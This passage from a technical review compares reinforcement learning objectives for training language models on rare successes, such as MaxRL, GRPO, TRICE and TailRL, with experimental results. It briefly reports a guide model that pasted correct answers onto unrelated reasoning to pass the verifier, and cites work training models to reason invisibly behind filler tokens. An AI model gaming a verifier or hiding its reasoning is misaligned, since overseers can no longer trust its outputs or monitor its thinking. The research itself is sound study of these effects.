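The cap on the weight disappears if training samples rollouts for a prompt until B are correct, then averages the score functions of those B. Each correct rollout is an independent draw from the model's correct rollouts, however many failures came before it, so the expected value of the average is ∇log p, without truncation.

Getting B successes takes B/p rollouts on average. For a single success, that is 2 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5, 100 at 0.01 and 10,000 at 0.0001. The number also varies a lot. On a hard prompt, about 5% of single successes take more than three times the average, and a batch isn't finished until its slowest prompt is. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* mentions methods that sample from the correct rollouts in this way, but prefers fixed groups because such sampling takes a lot of compute at low pass rates or is complicated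 to implement.

The hardest prompts use most of the rollouts. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of 1/p would be infinite. In practice, a developer has to stop at the first success or after M rollouts, whichever comes first. The prompt weight is then (1 − (1 − p)^M) / p, the same as for MaxRL with groups of M and no dropped term.

The expected number of rollouts turns out to be the same expression. Training draws the second rollout only if the first failed, the third only if the first two failed, and so on, so the expected number is

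1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(M − 1) = (1 − (1 − p)^M) / p

Under this rule, a prompt's weight equals the average number of rollouts sampled for it. With a limit of 128 rollouts, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with a pass rate of 0.01 gets a weight of 72. For a batch with nine prompts of the first kind and one of the second, the stopping rule uses about 90 rollouts on average, while fixed groups of 128 use 1,280 to produce the same weights. However, the stopping rule's gradient is much noisier, because it uses only one success on each easy prompt, while a fixed group averages about 64.

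As a baseline, MaxRL subtracts the average score of the whole group, which has an expected value of zero when the group size is fixed. This is no longer true if sampling stops at the first success, because the last rollout is then always correct. With no limit on the number of rollouts, subtracting the average would cut the weight from 2 to 1.2 at a pass rate of 0.5, but only from 100 to 96 at a pass rate of 0.01. The sum of the scores still has an expected value of zero, so a developer could subtract a fixed multiple of it without changing the expected gradient.

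### Giving hard prompts more rollouts

Adaptive allocation is a less extreme version of the same idea. If every rollout in a batch counts equally, a prompt with n rollouts contributes n · ∇p on average, so making n proportional to 1/p produces the log-likelihood weights without multiplying any gradient. Xiong and colleagues prefer this to an explicit weight because a small fixed group often contains no correct rollouts for a hard prompt, which makes the estimated gradient zero whatever the weight.

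Making n proportional to 1/p can take too many rollouts away from easy prompts. Xiong and colleagues therefore mainly use a hybrid, in which the number of rollouts is proportional to 1/√p and an explicit weight supplies the other factor of 1/√p. This split roughly minimizes the total noise for a fixed number of rollouts, if correct rollouts are about equally varied on every prompt. Under that assumption, a prompt with n rollouts and a total weight of 1/p contributes noise roughly proportional to 1/(p · n), and the sum of these terms is smallest when n is proportional to 1/√p.

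The next table divides 160 rollouts among the same ten prompts, rounding to whole rollouts.

| Rollouts proportional to | Rollouts on each easy prompt | Rollouts on the hard prompt | Chance of a success on the hard prompt | Noise relative to equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 16 | 16 | 15% | 1 |
| 1/√p | 10 | 70 | 51% | 0.44 |
| 1/p | 3 | 133 | 74% | 0.92 |

The hybrid more than triples the chance of finding a success on the hard prompt without using more rollouts in total, and it more than halves the noise. Allocating rollouts in proportion to 1/p finds a success even more often, but leaves only three rollouts for each easy prompt. The benefit depends on having easy prompts to take rollouts from. If all ten prompts were equally hard, each of these rules would give every prompt 16 rollouts.

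For expected correctness, by contrast, the weight is 1 and the noise from a prompt is roughly proportional to p/n when p is small, so the allocation with the least noise gives hard prompts fewer rollouts. Estimating the next step more accurately is therefore no reason to search for rare successes, but finding them may make later steps more productive.

All of this assumes that p is known. Some methods estimate it first with a few trial rollouts, but Xiong and colleagues point out that this fails on exactly the prompts that matter. Eight trial rollouts at a pass rate of 0.01 all fail 92% of the time, giving an estimate of zero, and the method may then drop the prompt. They propose two alternatives. One trains a small network to predict pass rates. The other keeps a running count of successes and attempts for each prompt, shrinks the old counts by a factor λ at each visit because the model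 has changed since, and estimates the pass rate as

(successes + α) / (attempts + α + β)

The constants α and β keep the estimate above zero even if every attempt has failed, but they also limit how hard a prompt can look. With α = β = 1, λ = 0.5 and 16 rollouts per visit, the count of attempts never exceeds 32, so the estimate can't fall below 1/34, or about 0.03. Prompts with true pass rates of 0.01 and 0.0001 would then usually get the same number of rollouts. The algorithm also sets a minimum and a maximum number of rollouts per prompt, which limits compute but brings back a cap on the weight.

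Xiong and colleagues also propose a sequential version that doesn't need an estimate of the pass rate. It keeps sampling each prompt until it has collected enough signal, for example a set number of correct responses. They report that their methods beat GRPO on several benchmarks and converge up to twice as fast with the same total number of rollouts. Some of that gain may come from the change in objective, since GRPO weights prompts differently, so the speedup doesn't isolate the benefit of finding more successes.

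### Discarding groups with identical rewards

Other systems discard groups without any contrast. Xiong and colleagues give the example of DAPO, a 2025 training recipe that filters out groups in which all rollouts are correct or all are incorrect. GRPO and RLOO both subtract a mean of the rewards, so every advantage in these groups is already zero. Filtering them out under either method doesn't change the relative weights of prompts, so it doesn't shift training toward prompts of medium difficulty.

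Discarding groups can still change the size of the update. Suppose half of all groups have mixed rewards, and the system draws new prompts until it has a full batch of such groups. The average update then doubles, because the batch no longer includes groups that contribute zero. It doubles for every prompt, so a higher learning rate would have the same average effect. Discarding does give the developer a batch with more usable groups and less noise, but the system must also generate the groups it discards.

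Discarding groups of rollouts changes the objective when those groups have a gradient. Under REINFORCE without a baseline, a group whose rollouts are all correct still updates the model, and discarding such groups lowers a prompt's weight from 1 to 1 − p^(N − 1), where p is the pass rate and N is the number of rollouts per group. With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of 0.99, the weight drops to 0.14, so the filter turns expected correctness into an objective that gives little weight to easy prompts. If the loss includes a KL penalty, discarding a group also removes the penalty on its rollouts.

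Xiong and colleagues object that a model will never learn difficult prompts if training systematically discards them. This is true if the developer permanently removes a prompt after a few groups with no correct answers. If the prompt stays in the training set, though, discarding such a group loses nothing that GRPO would have used. Their stronger objection is that discarding these groups wastes compute, since they take as much to generate as any others.

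### Keeping an old success in memory

In 2023, Phan and colleagues tried to make each success more useful for training by storing it. Their method, TRICE, keeps one chain of thought in memory for every training question.

1. It picks a batch of questions and samples one new chain for each from the current model.
2. If a new chain reaches the correct answer, it replaces the chain in memory. Otherwise the old chain stays.
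3. It averages the score functions of the stored chains that are correct, and skips questions that don't have one yet.

A question with a pass rate of 0.01 yields a new correct chain on only one visit in a hundred. But once TRICE has a correct chain for that question in memory, the question contributes a full score function on every visit, as the log-likelihood gradient requires. TRICE doesn't need a success in the current group, so it has no cap at N.

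The statistical justification comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a distribution by repeatedly updating an old sample. If the model stayed fixed, the stored chain of thought would eventually be a fair sample of the model's correct chains. But training changes the model, so the stored chain comes from an earlier version and the gradient is biased. Phan and colleagues expect the bias to be small if the pass rate is high or the model changes slowly. Hard questions have low pass rates, so their gradients are the most biased.

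On GSM8K, TRICE ran for 5,000 steps with 128 questions each, or about 86 visits to each of the 7,473 training questions. If a question's pass rate stayed at 0.01, the model would write a new correct chain for it less than once on average in the whole run. TRICE would keep raising the probability of one old chain, much like supervised training on a single worked solution. Because that chain is correct, this does raise the pass rate, and new correct chains then replace old ones more often.

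TRICE also adjusts for new chains that fail. It subtracts β times the newly sampled chain's score function from the stored chain's score function, where β is the average acceptance rate among the other questions in the batch. Like a baseline, this leaves the expected gradient unchanged. When the model is nearly always right, β is close to 1 and the terms for correct new chains almost cancel, so the noise falls toward zero. When successes are rare, β is close to 0 and the correction has very little effect.

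A memory of correct solutions still has to get its first one from somewhere. On BIG-Bench Hard, Phan and colleagues filled the memory initially by giving the model the correct answer in the prompt and asking for the reasoning. On GSM8K, they found that this made training slower and the results worse, so they started from the model's own unaided attempts instead. They suspect that a model shown the answer may write untrustworthy explanations.

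Another experiment supports that suspicion. A separate guide model, which saw the correct answer, was trained to propose chains. In one run, it learned to copy the main model's reasoning and then paste in the correct answer, whether or not the reasoning led there. The KL divergence between the two models was only 0.61 for the reasoning but 42.5 for the final answer. Hints can therefore fill a memory with chains that the verifier accepts but that don't make hard questions easier to reason through.

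For the main comparison, Phan and colleagues froze the weights of PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google language model, and trained only a sequence of vectors placed before each question. The table gives each method's accuracy on test questions with greedy decoding and the share of training questions for which the method obtained a valid chain.

| | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K questions with a valid chain | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy | BIG-Bench Hard questions with a valid chain |
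|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 53.5% | 80.2% | 62.0% | 91.6% |
| TRICE | 74.7% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 98.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9% | not reported | 64.6% | not reported |

STaR's gaps in coverage were part of the argument for the log-likelihood objective, but TRICE had more chances to find a correct chain for each question. With 86 sampled attempts, a question with a constant pass rate of only 0.05 has a 99% chance of getting at least one correct chain, whereas STaR had only ten rounds of greedy decoding.

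The comparison with rejection sampling is more informative about the memory itself. Rejection sampling drew four new chains for each question, averaged the gradients of the correct ones, and used a quarter as many questions per batch to keep compute equal. If it averaged separately for each question, this is MaxRL's estimator with N = 4 and no baseline. It scored 3.2 points higher than TRICE on GSM8K. With a majority vote over 40 samples, the gap grew to 4.7 points (87.0% against 82.3%). In their discussion, Phan and colleagues list rejection sampling among the baselines that TRICE outperforms, which is true on BIG-Bench Hard but not on GSM8K.

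Different learning rates complicate the comparison on GSM8K. Phan and colleagues used 1.0 for TRICE but 0.1 for rejection sampling, where the higher rate made training unstable. They also found that TRICE reached high accuracy on the training questions much faster, so it may have fitted those questions more closely without generalizing as well. Whatever the reason, rejection sampling did better on held-out problems, even with no memory and a cap of at most four. Obtaining a correct chain for nearly every training question evidently isn't enough to produce the better model.

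### Partial success and Tail-Likelihood RL

Memories, stopping rules and adaptive allocation all depend on finding a fully correct rollout. If the verifier can grade rollouts on a scale, training can start from partial successes. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the log-likelihood objective to graded rewards. Its method, TailRL, treats each reward level as a separate pass mark.

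Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let p(τ) be the probability that a rollout's reward exceeds the threshold τ. The expected reward is the area under this curve, and TailRL takes the logarithm before integrating:

expected reward = ∫ p(τ) dτ

TailRL objective = ∫ log p(τ) dτ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. If a model gets a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.20, a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, and 0 otherwise, then p(τ) is 0.21 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0.01 for those above. TailRL gives the lower thresholds a weight of 1/0.21, or about 4.8, and the upper ones a weight of 100. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, all thresholds correspond to the same event and the objective is log p.

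To estimate the gradient from a group of N rollouts, TailRL divides the credit for each threshold equally among the rollouts that exceed it. A rollout therefore earns N times as much credit for a threshold that it alone exceeds as for one that every rollout exceeds. As in MaxRL, each threshold's weight is capped at N, and subtracting the group's mean credit lowers the cap to N − 1. TailRL therefore can't remove the limit on rare events, but it helps because exceeding the lower thresholds isn't rare.

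When rewards are graded, rather than only 0 or 1, the choice of method can change the direction of the update from a given group as well as its size. For example, in a group of 16 maze attempts, one might find a shortest path and receive a reward of 1, five might get partway and receive 0.25, and ten might hit a wall and receive 0.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage, mean subtraction | Advantage, TailRL |
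|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path (1 rollout) | 1 | 0.86 | 11.67 |
| Partway (5 rollouts) | 0.25 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| Hits a wall (10 rollouts) | 0 | −0.14 | −1 |

Mean subtraction makes the partial attempts more likely because their rewards are above the group's average. GRPO does the same, since it only rescales these advantages. TailRL makes them less likely because the group contains a better attempt. If the successful rollout were missing and eleven had hit a wall, TailRL would also make the partial attempts more likely.

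Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested this on mazes drawn as text on a 17-by-17 grid. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to imitate paths that reach the goal, and saved seven versions of it. The chance that one attempt followed a shortest path ranged from 0.012% for the weakest version to 0.83% for the strongest. They then trained each version for 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each of 256 mazes per step, and repeated every run with three random seeds. Attempts that ended closer to the goal earned partial credit, but only a shortest path earned the full reward of 1.

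The stronger versions of the model learned well with GRPO, RLOO and TailRL. The weakest versions, which succeeded in about one attempt in ten thousand, learned reliably with TailRL but not with GRPO or RLOO. PKPO, which trains on the best of k attempts for one chosen k, improved every version but did worse than TailRL when the model had only one attempt.

GRPO and RLOO failed even though they should have found some shortest paths. At a success rate of 0.012%, 4,096 attempts per step produce about one shortest path every two steps. In another comparison, which started from a success rate of 0.024%, Ramasubramanian and colleagues varied the group size from 4 to 256. With 256 mazes per step, the largest groups would produce about 16 shortest paths per step at the start of training. RLOO still ended with a success rate of zero, and GRPO stayed near zero at every group size. TailRL learned with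 groups of 16, which produce about one success per step. In this experiment, how the methods used their successes mattered more than how many they found.

The number of rollouts also mattered. With groups of four, TailRL stayed near the floor too. Groups of this size produce about one success every four steps and limit the weight after mean subtraction to 3 instead of 15. The sweep changes the frequency of successes and the maximum weight together, so it doesn't show which prevented learning.

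The maze experiment gave partial credit, which limits what its result implies for binary rewards. In the weakest runs, GRPO and RLOO lost most of their randomness within a few hundred steps, and their path lengths hardly changed afterward. This fits the example in the table, where mean subtraction reinforces partial attempts at the expense of rarer, better ones. Had the rewards been only 1 or 0, RLOO would have had no partial attempts to reinforce and might only have learned slowly. The experiment also lacked a MaxRL run that rewarded only full successes, which would have shown how much of TailRL's advantage came from the graded reward and how much from the logarithm.

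In a second experiment, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained to rewrite slow programs to run faster. The reward was the speedup for a correct program and zero for an incorrect one, so copying the input always earned a reward of 1. Before training, 2.1% of the rewrites were both correct and faster, so a batch of 1,024 rollouts contained about 20 of them, enough to learn from. GRPO and RLOO nevertheless converged on copying, with a mean reward just below 1. TailRL produced more incorrect programs than either but reached a mean reward of 2.92. GRPO and RLOO are supposed to maximize mean reward, so this is another case in which training on a logarithm raised the mean reward more than training on the mean itself did.

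A developer could make success less rare by lowering the pass mark instead of using the whole scale. Ramasubramanian and colleagues tried this with a model that draws a box around the object in a photograph. Each box is scored by its overlap with the correct box, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. They compared MaxRL, trained to exceed an overlap of 0.5, with TailRL, trained on the full scale. Both exceeded 0.5 on about 78% of the images. TailRL exceeded 0.9 on about 39% and MaxRL on only 2%, because MaxRL's training rewarded every box above 0.5 equally.

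This remedy depends on a reward that measures progress toward the right answer. In a maze, the reward can be based on the distance to the goal, and in programming, on the share of tests passed. A mathematics problem with a single boxed answer has no such measure unless the developer substitutes one, such as the probability that the model gives the reference answer after its chain of thought, which Lin and Ie used.

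## What the training experiments show

The most direct evidence on the two objectives comes from four experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. In each, Tajwar and colleagues trained the same starting model with MaxRL and with at least one other method, using the same prompts and number of rollouts.

| Experiment | Model | Training | Rollouts per prompt | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
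| Image classification | ResNet-50, from scratch | ImageNet, 20 epochs | varied | REINFORCE, GRPO, exact cross-entropy |
| Mazes | Transformer with 3 million parameters | 1 million mazes, 9,000 steps | 4 to 128 | RLOO, GRPO |
| GSM8K | SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 7,473 questions, about 50 epochs | 128 | RLOO, GRPO |
| POLARIS-53K | Qwen3, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | about 50,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 steps | 16 | GRPO |

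REINFORCE and RLOO maximize expected correctness, but GRPO doesn't. The experiment with the largest models therefore compares two ways of favoring hard prompts and doesn't test expected correctness as an objective.

### Accuracy with one attempt

For the image classifier, cross-entropy is the exact log-likelihood objective. MaxRL came close to its performance with 1,024 or more rollouts per image. GRPO improved with more rollouts but still did worse, and REINFORCE hardly learned.

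In the maze experiment, Tajwar and colleagues first taught a small transformer to imitate correct paths so that it could solve some mazes before reinforcement learning began. They then trained it with different numbers of rollouts per maze and tested it on 256 new mazes. RLOO with 128 rollouts did worse than MaxRL with four, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. Both results held for pass@1 and every larger k they tested.

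The RLOO result is surprising because MaxRL with four rollouts reweights the mazes only mildly. Its weight can't exceed 3, and a maze with a pass rate of 0.01 gets 1.7 times the weight of one at 0.5. Small differences can build up over 9,000 steps, since the more often the model solves a maze, the more successes it has to learn from. But such a large gap from a small change in weights is also a reason to look for other differences between the runs, such as the effective step size.

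Tajwar and colleagues compared more methods on GSM8K and in a maze setting that used less compute, with 32 mazes per step for 20,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. Differential Smoothing encourages randomness only in high-reward rollouts, and SELF focuses training on problems with low success rates. PKPO used pass@16 as its training objective.

| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
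|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | not reported | not reported | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| Differential Smoothing | 50.0 | 58.7 | 31.4 | 52.3 |
| SELF | 46.1 | 87.5 | not reported | not reported |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL has the highest pass@1 in both settings, but its lead over GRPO is 45 percentage points on the mazes and only 4 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook them only at about epoch 30. With only 10 epochs of training, either of the other two methods would therefore have given a higher pass@1 than MaxRL.

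RLOO trains directly on pass@1, so its lower pass@1 needs an explanation. Overfitting could explain it on GSM8K, where the model saw each question about 50 times. That is less plausible for the mazes, because the model saw each maze only about twice in the 9,000-step runs. The maze result therefore better supports the argument that log-likelihood is easier to optimize, even when the only goal is a high average pass rate.

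During training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a higher pass@1 with MaxRL than with GRPO on all three test sets that Tajwar and colleagues tracked. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was at first worse with MaxRL than with GRPO, but finished ahead. Tajwar and colleagues describe the final pass@1 results with MaxRL as similar or better, a much weaker result than the one for mazes.

### Accuracy with many attempts

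MaxRL's advantage is much larger when the model has many attempts. On GSM8K, it led GRPO by 4 points at pass@1 and by 35 at pass@1024. With many attempts, RLOO and GRPO ended up well below the untrained model, while MaxRL stayed above it for much of the training run.

On GSM8K, a model trained with PKPO to maximize pass@16 scored 53.6% on that metric, compared with 60.3% for MaxRL. This is further evidence that training on a metric isn't always the best way to improve it. But part of the gap may come from noise in PKPO's gradient estimates, since Takashiro and colleagues improved on PKPO just by subtracting a baseline. With the larger Qwen3 model, MaxRL matched or beat PKPO for k = 4, 8 and 16.

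Tajwar and colleagues tested the two Qwen3 models on AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva, four sets of mathematics and science problems. MaxRL had higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. In the full text of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, they call their overall results Pareto dominance, but in the 2026 conference abstract they claim only that MaxRL consistently outperforms standard reinforcement learning and GRPO. The abstract's wording fits the results better, given MaxRL's slow start on GSM8K.

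Models trained with MaxRL needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than models trained with GRPO to reach the same pass@k. This saves compute for someone with a perfect verifier, such as a proof checker, who can discard every wrong answer.

MaxRL's advantage over GRPO is smaller without a verifier. Tajwar and colleagues took the most common answer among 4,096 samples from the 4-billion-parameter model on the AIME sets and BeyondAIME, and among 2,048 on MATH-500 and Minerva. MaxRL scored 74.0% on MATH-500 against GRPO's 72.4%, and 28.7% on Minerva against 27.2%. On AIME 2025 it scored 26.7% against 23.3%, a one-problem difference out of 30. The exception was BeyondAIME, where MaxRL scored 14% and GRPO 7%.

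In another test, each model made 4,096 attempts at every AIME 2025 problem. The base model and the GRPO model each solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the MaxRL model solved 27, including three that neither of the others solved. But the MaxRL model was right in only 15 of its 12,288 attempts at those three problems, or 0.12%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. A model that varies its wrong answers more could therefore solve extra problems by chance, without reasoning any better.

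To show that the 15 solutions were new, Tajwar and colleagues measured the solutions' perplexity under the other models. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The 15 solutions had much higher perplexity than 15 incorrect solutions from the base model. That comparison is weak, because a model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to another model's. Incorrect solutions from the MaxRL model would have been a better control.

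### Gradient norms and prompts with a success

The measured gradients agree well with the theory. After 1,500 training steps on image classification, Tajwar and colleagues plotted gradient length against pass rate for 1,000 validation images, using 131,072 rollouts per image to keep sampling error low. For cross-entropy and MaxRL, the gradients were longest on images with pass rates near 0 and became shorter as the pass rate rose, while for GRPO they were longest near 0.5.

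These shapes match the earlier one-parameter calculation, where the gradient is proportional to 1 − p under log-likelihood and to √(p(1 − p)) under idealized GRPO. The GRPO gradient is largest at p = 0.5. REINFORCE's gradients were tiny, and no image had a pass rate above 0.003.

In a similar measurement on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, MaxRL again produced the largest gradients on prompts with pass rates close to zero. REINFORCE did produce gradients with this pretrained model, but they were still small on hard prompts.

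Tajwar and colleagues also measured the share of training prompts that had at least one correct rollout in their group. Throughout training, this share was higher with MaxRL than with GRPO for all three language models, and higher than with GRPO or RLOO on the mazes. This supports the idea that progress on some prompts makes others learnable, though it can't show how much of that progress came from the objective's weights.

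### Why would the logarithm preserve coverage?

The results at large k are puzzling, because both objectives treat all correct chains of thought for a prompt alike. Suppose three correct chains have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, one incorrect chain has the remaining 0.5, and each chain has its own score in a softmax. If we follow the exact gradient until the pass rate reaches 0.99, the most probable correct chain's share of correct rollouts rises from 60% to 88%. Both objectives give this result, since on a single prompt the logarithm changes only the speed of training.

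So the logarithm does nothing to preserve a prompt's less common solutions. But coverage depends mostly on how many problems the model can solve at all. In 1,024 attempts, the model will almost certainly solve a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 at least once. If pass@1024 is only 49%, as it was for GRPO on GSM8K, then about half of the problems have pass rates so low that a thousand attempts usually all fail. It remains to explain why training with RLOO or GRPO leaves so many problems with such low pass rates.

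#### Less pressure on solved prompts

Tajwar and colleagues suggest that GRPO may lose coverage because the weight it gives prompts rises again on very easy ones. But RLOO, whose weight doesn't rise there, had practically the same pass@1024 on GSM8K as GRPO.

Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. A method called ZPD weights each prompt by p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This weight is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 0.01 at both 0.01 and 0.99. ZPD therefore gives solved prompts very little weight, yet MaxRL's pass@2048 on GSM8K was about 30% higher. Another method used the weight 1/(2√p), which keeps falling as prompts get easier, as MaxRL's does, but favors hard prompts less strongly. MaxRL beat it by about 20% on the same metric. Reducing the weight on easy prompts therefore isn't enough to match MaxRL, and the extra weight on hard ones seems to matter more.

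#### Overtraining

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute lost coverage to updates that no longer help the model solve new problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

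Separate models were then trained, each only on prompts with a given number of successes in eight rollouts. Training on prompts with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult test sets. Training on prompts with more successes lowered it, and the drop tended to grow with the number of successes.

The method behind this apparent support for log-likelihood differs from MaxRL. Chen and colleagues gave correct rollouts a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, without subtracting a group mean, so a group of eight failures still trains the model to make those failures less likely. MaxRL, GRPO and RLOO all skip such groups, so they can't gain coverage this way.

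Their masking experiments have a similar limitation. They started from a method that gives correct rollouts less weight than incorrect ones, then removed updates from prompts that the model had mostly solved.

| Updates removed | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Groups with 8 of 8 correct | 36.5 | 77.6 | 32.6 | 80.2 |
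| Groups with 6 or more correct | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Base model, no training | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement in pass@256 came from removing groups in which every rollout was correct. RLOO, GRPO and MaxRL already give these groups an advantage of zero, so removing them can't be why MaxRL keeps more coverage than the other two.

Long training on a small set of questions probably contributed to the gap on GSM8K, where training with RLOO and GRPO continued for 40 epochs after their best pass@1. But repetition can't be the whole explanation. In the maze setting, which takes less compute, 20,000 steps used only 640,000 mazes from a pool of a million, and GRPO's pass@256 was still only 3.4 points above its pass@1.

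#### Transfer between prompts

Shared parameters are a more promising explanation. Tajwar and colleagues checked the pass rate of every GSM8K training question every 10 epochs. With RLOO and GRPO, pass rates moved toward both extremes, so that the model solved most questions either every time or never. With MaxRL, pass rates stayed spread out and gradually rose.

A small exact gradient step on one question can only raise that question's pass rate, and a question with no successes in its group doesn't affect the update. So if the model no longer solves a question it used to solve occasionally, the most likely cause is updates from other questions. Barakat and colleagues measured this kind of interference in other models. MaxRL gives hard questions a larger share of the update, so their gradients can better counteract the harm from easier ones. What the model learns from the hard questions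 may also help it solve hard test problems.

This explanation fits the comparisons with ZPD and with the weight 1/(2√p), but the evidence is indirect because nobody measured interference during these runs. Noisy gradients could also drive some pass rates to zero. Tajwar and colleagues could test the interference explanation by measuring how each method's updates change the pass rates of hard questions that are not in the batch.

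Another possible explanation is the balance between rewarding successes and punishing failures. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) compares different advantage rules on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and reports that the loss of randomness in a model's outputs depends on the ratio of total positive to total negative weight. This ratio can't explain differences between MaxRL and RLOO or GRPO, because each method's advantages add up to zero in every group, so the ratio is always 1. Yet both Qwen3 models kept more randomness and wrote longer chains of thought when trained with MaxRL than with GRPO.

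### What the comparisons control for

Tajwar and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method in a given experiment, but report trying several rates only for image classification. MaxRL's gradients were larger than GRPO's in both Qwen3 runs, so the same learning rate may have produced steps of different sizes, which is the problem Zheng raised. Adam's rescaling would remove part of this difference.

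The lower accuracy of RLOO and GRPO on GSM8K might be due to steps that were too large. A lower learning rate might have slowed their loss of coverage, but only a separate learning-rate sweep for each method would settle this. Steps that were too small can't easily explain the lower accuracy, because both methods peaked before MaxRL did.

The sampling temperature could also affect the size of the gap. Tajwar and colleagues trained the language models at a temperature of 1.0 but tested them at 0.6 with the least probable tokens excluded, which makes outputs less varied. This probably hurts pass@k most for a model that has already lost much of its randomness, so testing GRPO at several temperatures would show how much coverage it has actually lost.

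The training experiments also left out the KL penalty, which might have kept the GRPO and RLOO models closer to the base model and preserved some coverage. They did test an entropy bonus, but it raised GRPO's pass@1024 on GSM8K only from 48.8% to 51.6%.

The results tables give one number per method and no variation across random seeds. A 45-point lead on mazes is unlikely to be luck, but the 1.8-point lead over Differential Smoothing in pass@1 on GSM8K could well be. Ramasubramanian and colleagues ran maze experiments with three seeds, but they tested TailRL instead of MaxRL, so their runs don't show how much MaxRL's results vary.

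These models are all small by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters, and every run used only fresh rollouts. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* that training on old rollouts can go badly wrong. Fahim Tajwar, Guanning Zeng and Andrea Zanette worked on both that paper and the original MaxRL paper.

One experiment replayed all the rollouts from a MaxRL run with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, starting again from the base model and applying the same MaxRL updates in the original order. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose at first but fell to nearly zero by step 100. With a correction for the difference between the model being trained and the one that generated the rollouts, accuracy followed the original run until about step 600 and then dropped sharply.

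Sheng and colleagues blame the baseline. Subtracting it has no average effect on fresh rollouts, but once the model being trained differs from the one that wrote the rollouts, it pushes the new model further away from the old one. In their formula, the strength of this push on a prompt is the prompt weight times the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.01, this is 0.01 for RLOO, about 0.1 for GRPO and 1 for MaxRL. MaxRL may therefore be more sensitive to old rollouts on hard prompts. But the pull toward successful rollouts grows by the same factor, and they report this kind of replay only for MaxRL.

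### Later uses and independent tests

Sheng and colleagues also ran MaxRL on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The model's accuracy rose from near zero to a high level, which confirms that MaxRL can learn a task the model almost always fails at first. They then trained the base model by ordinary supervised learning on only the last of the 1,000 batches of rollouts, without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its pass@k, averaged over several values of k, came within 0.9 percentage points of the MaxRL model's. The base model can evidently learn the improved behavior quickly from the rollouts of a model that already has it, so the choice of objective matters most before training has produced that behavior. This is follow-up work from the original group, however, and doesn't independently replicate MaxRL's advantage over other methods.

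Other researchers have adopted MaxRL without testing whether it helps. Yang's ANCORA system uses it to train a model that invents the programming tasks it learns to solve. The model's pass@1 on one benchmark rose from 26.6% to 81.5%, but the system has many other components, and Yang made no controlled comparison of MaxRL's advantage estimates with GRPO's. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes using MaxRL's advantage estimates to train models to multiply four-digit numbers while writing only filler tokens before the answer.

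Outside groups have compared expected correctness and GRPO more closely. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on MATH-500, GRPO scored 77.5% at pass@1 and 93.0% at pass@256, while REINFORCE scored 75.5% and 92.0%. On AIME 2025, GRPO was slightly ahead at pass@1 but solved one problem fewer than REINFORCE at pass@256. Both methods scored below the base model at pass@256 on both test sets. At this scale, GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts improved accuracy slightly but didn't prevent the loss of coverage.

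An experiment in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, favors expected correctness. Its developers trained a search agent twice with groups of 16 rollouts, changing only whether they divided the advantages by the standard deviation. During training, the agent's score on 200 held-out prompts ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 without the division and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it. The score was higher without the division at every matching evaluation.

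The agent's rewards included partial credit, which gives a specific reason for this result. If one rollout scores 0.1 more than 15 others with equal scores, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 3.75, the same as if it had scored a full point more. This can't happen when every reward is either 0 or 1. The experiment is a good reason to check the effect of GRPO's normalization before applying it to partial credit, but it doesn't show how expected correctness would compare with log-likelihood on a search task with right-or-wrong rewards.

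## What happens when a rare success is false

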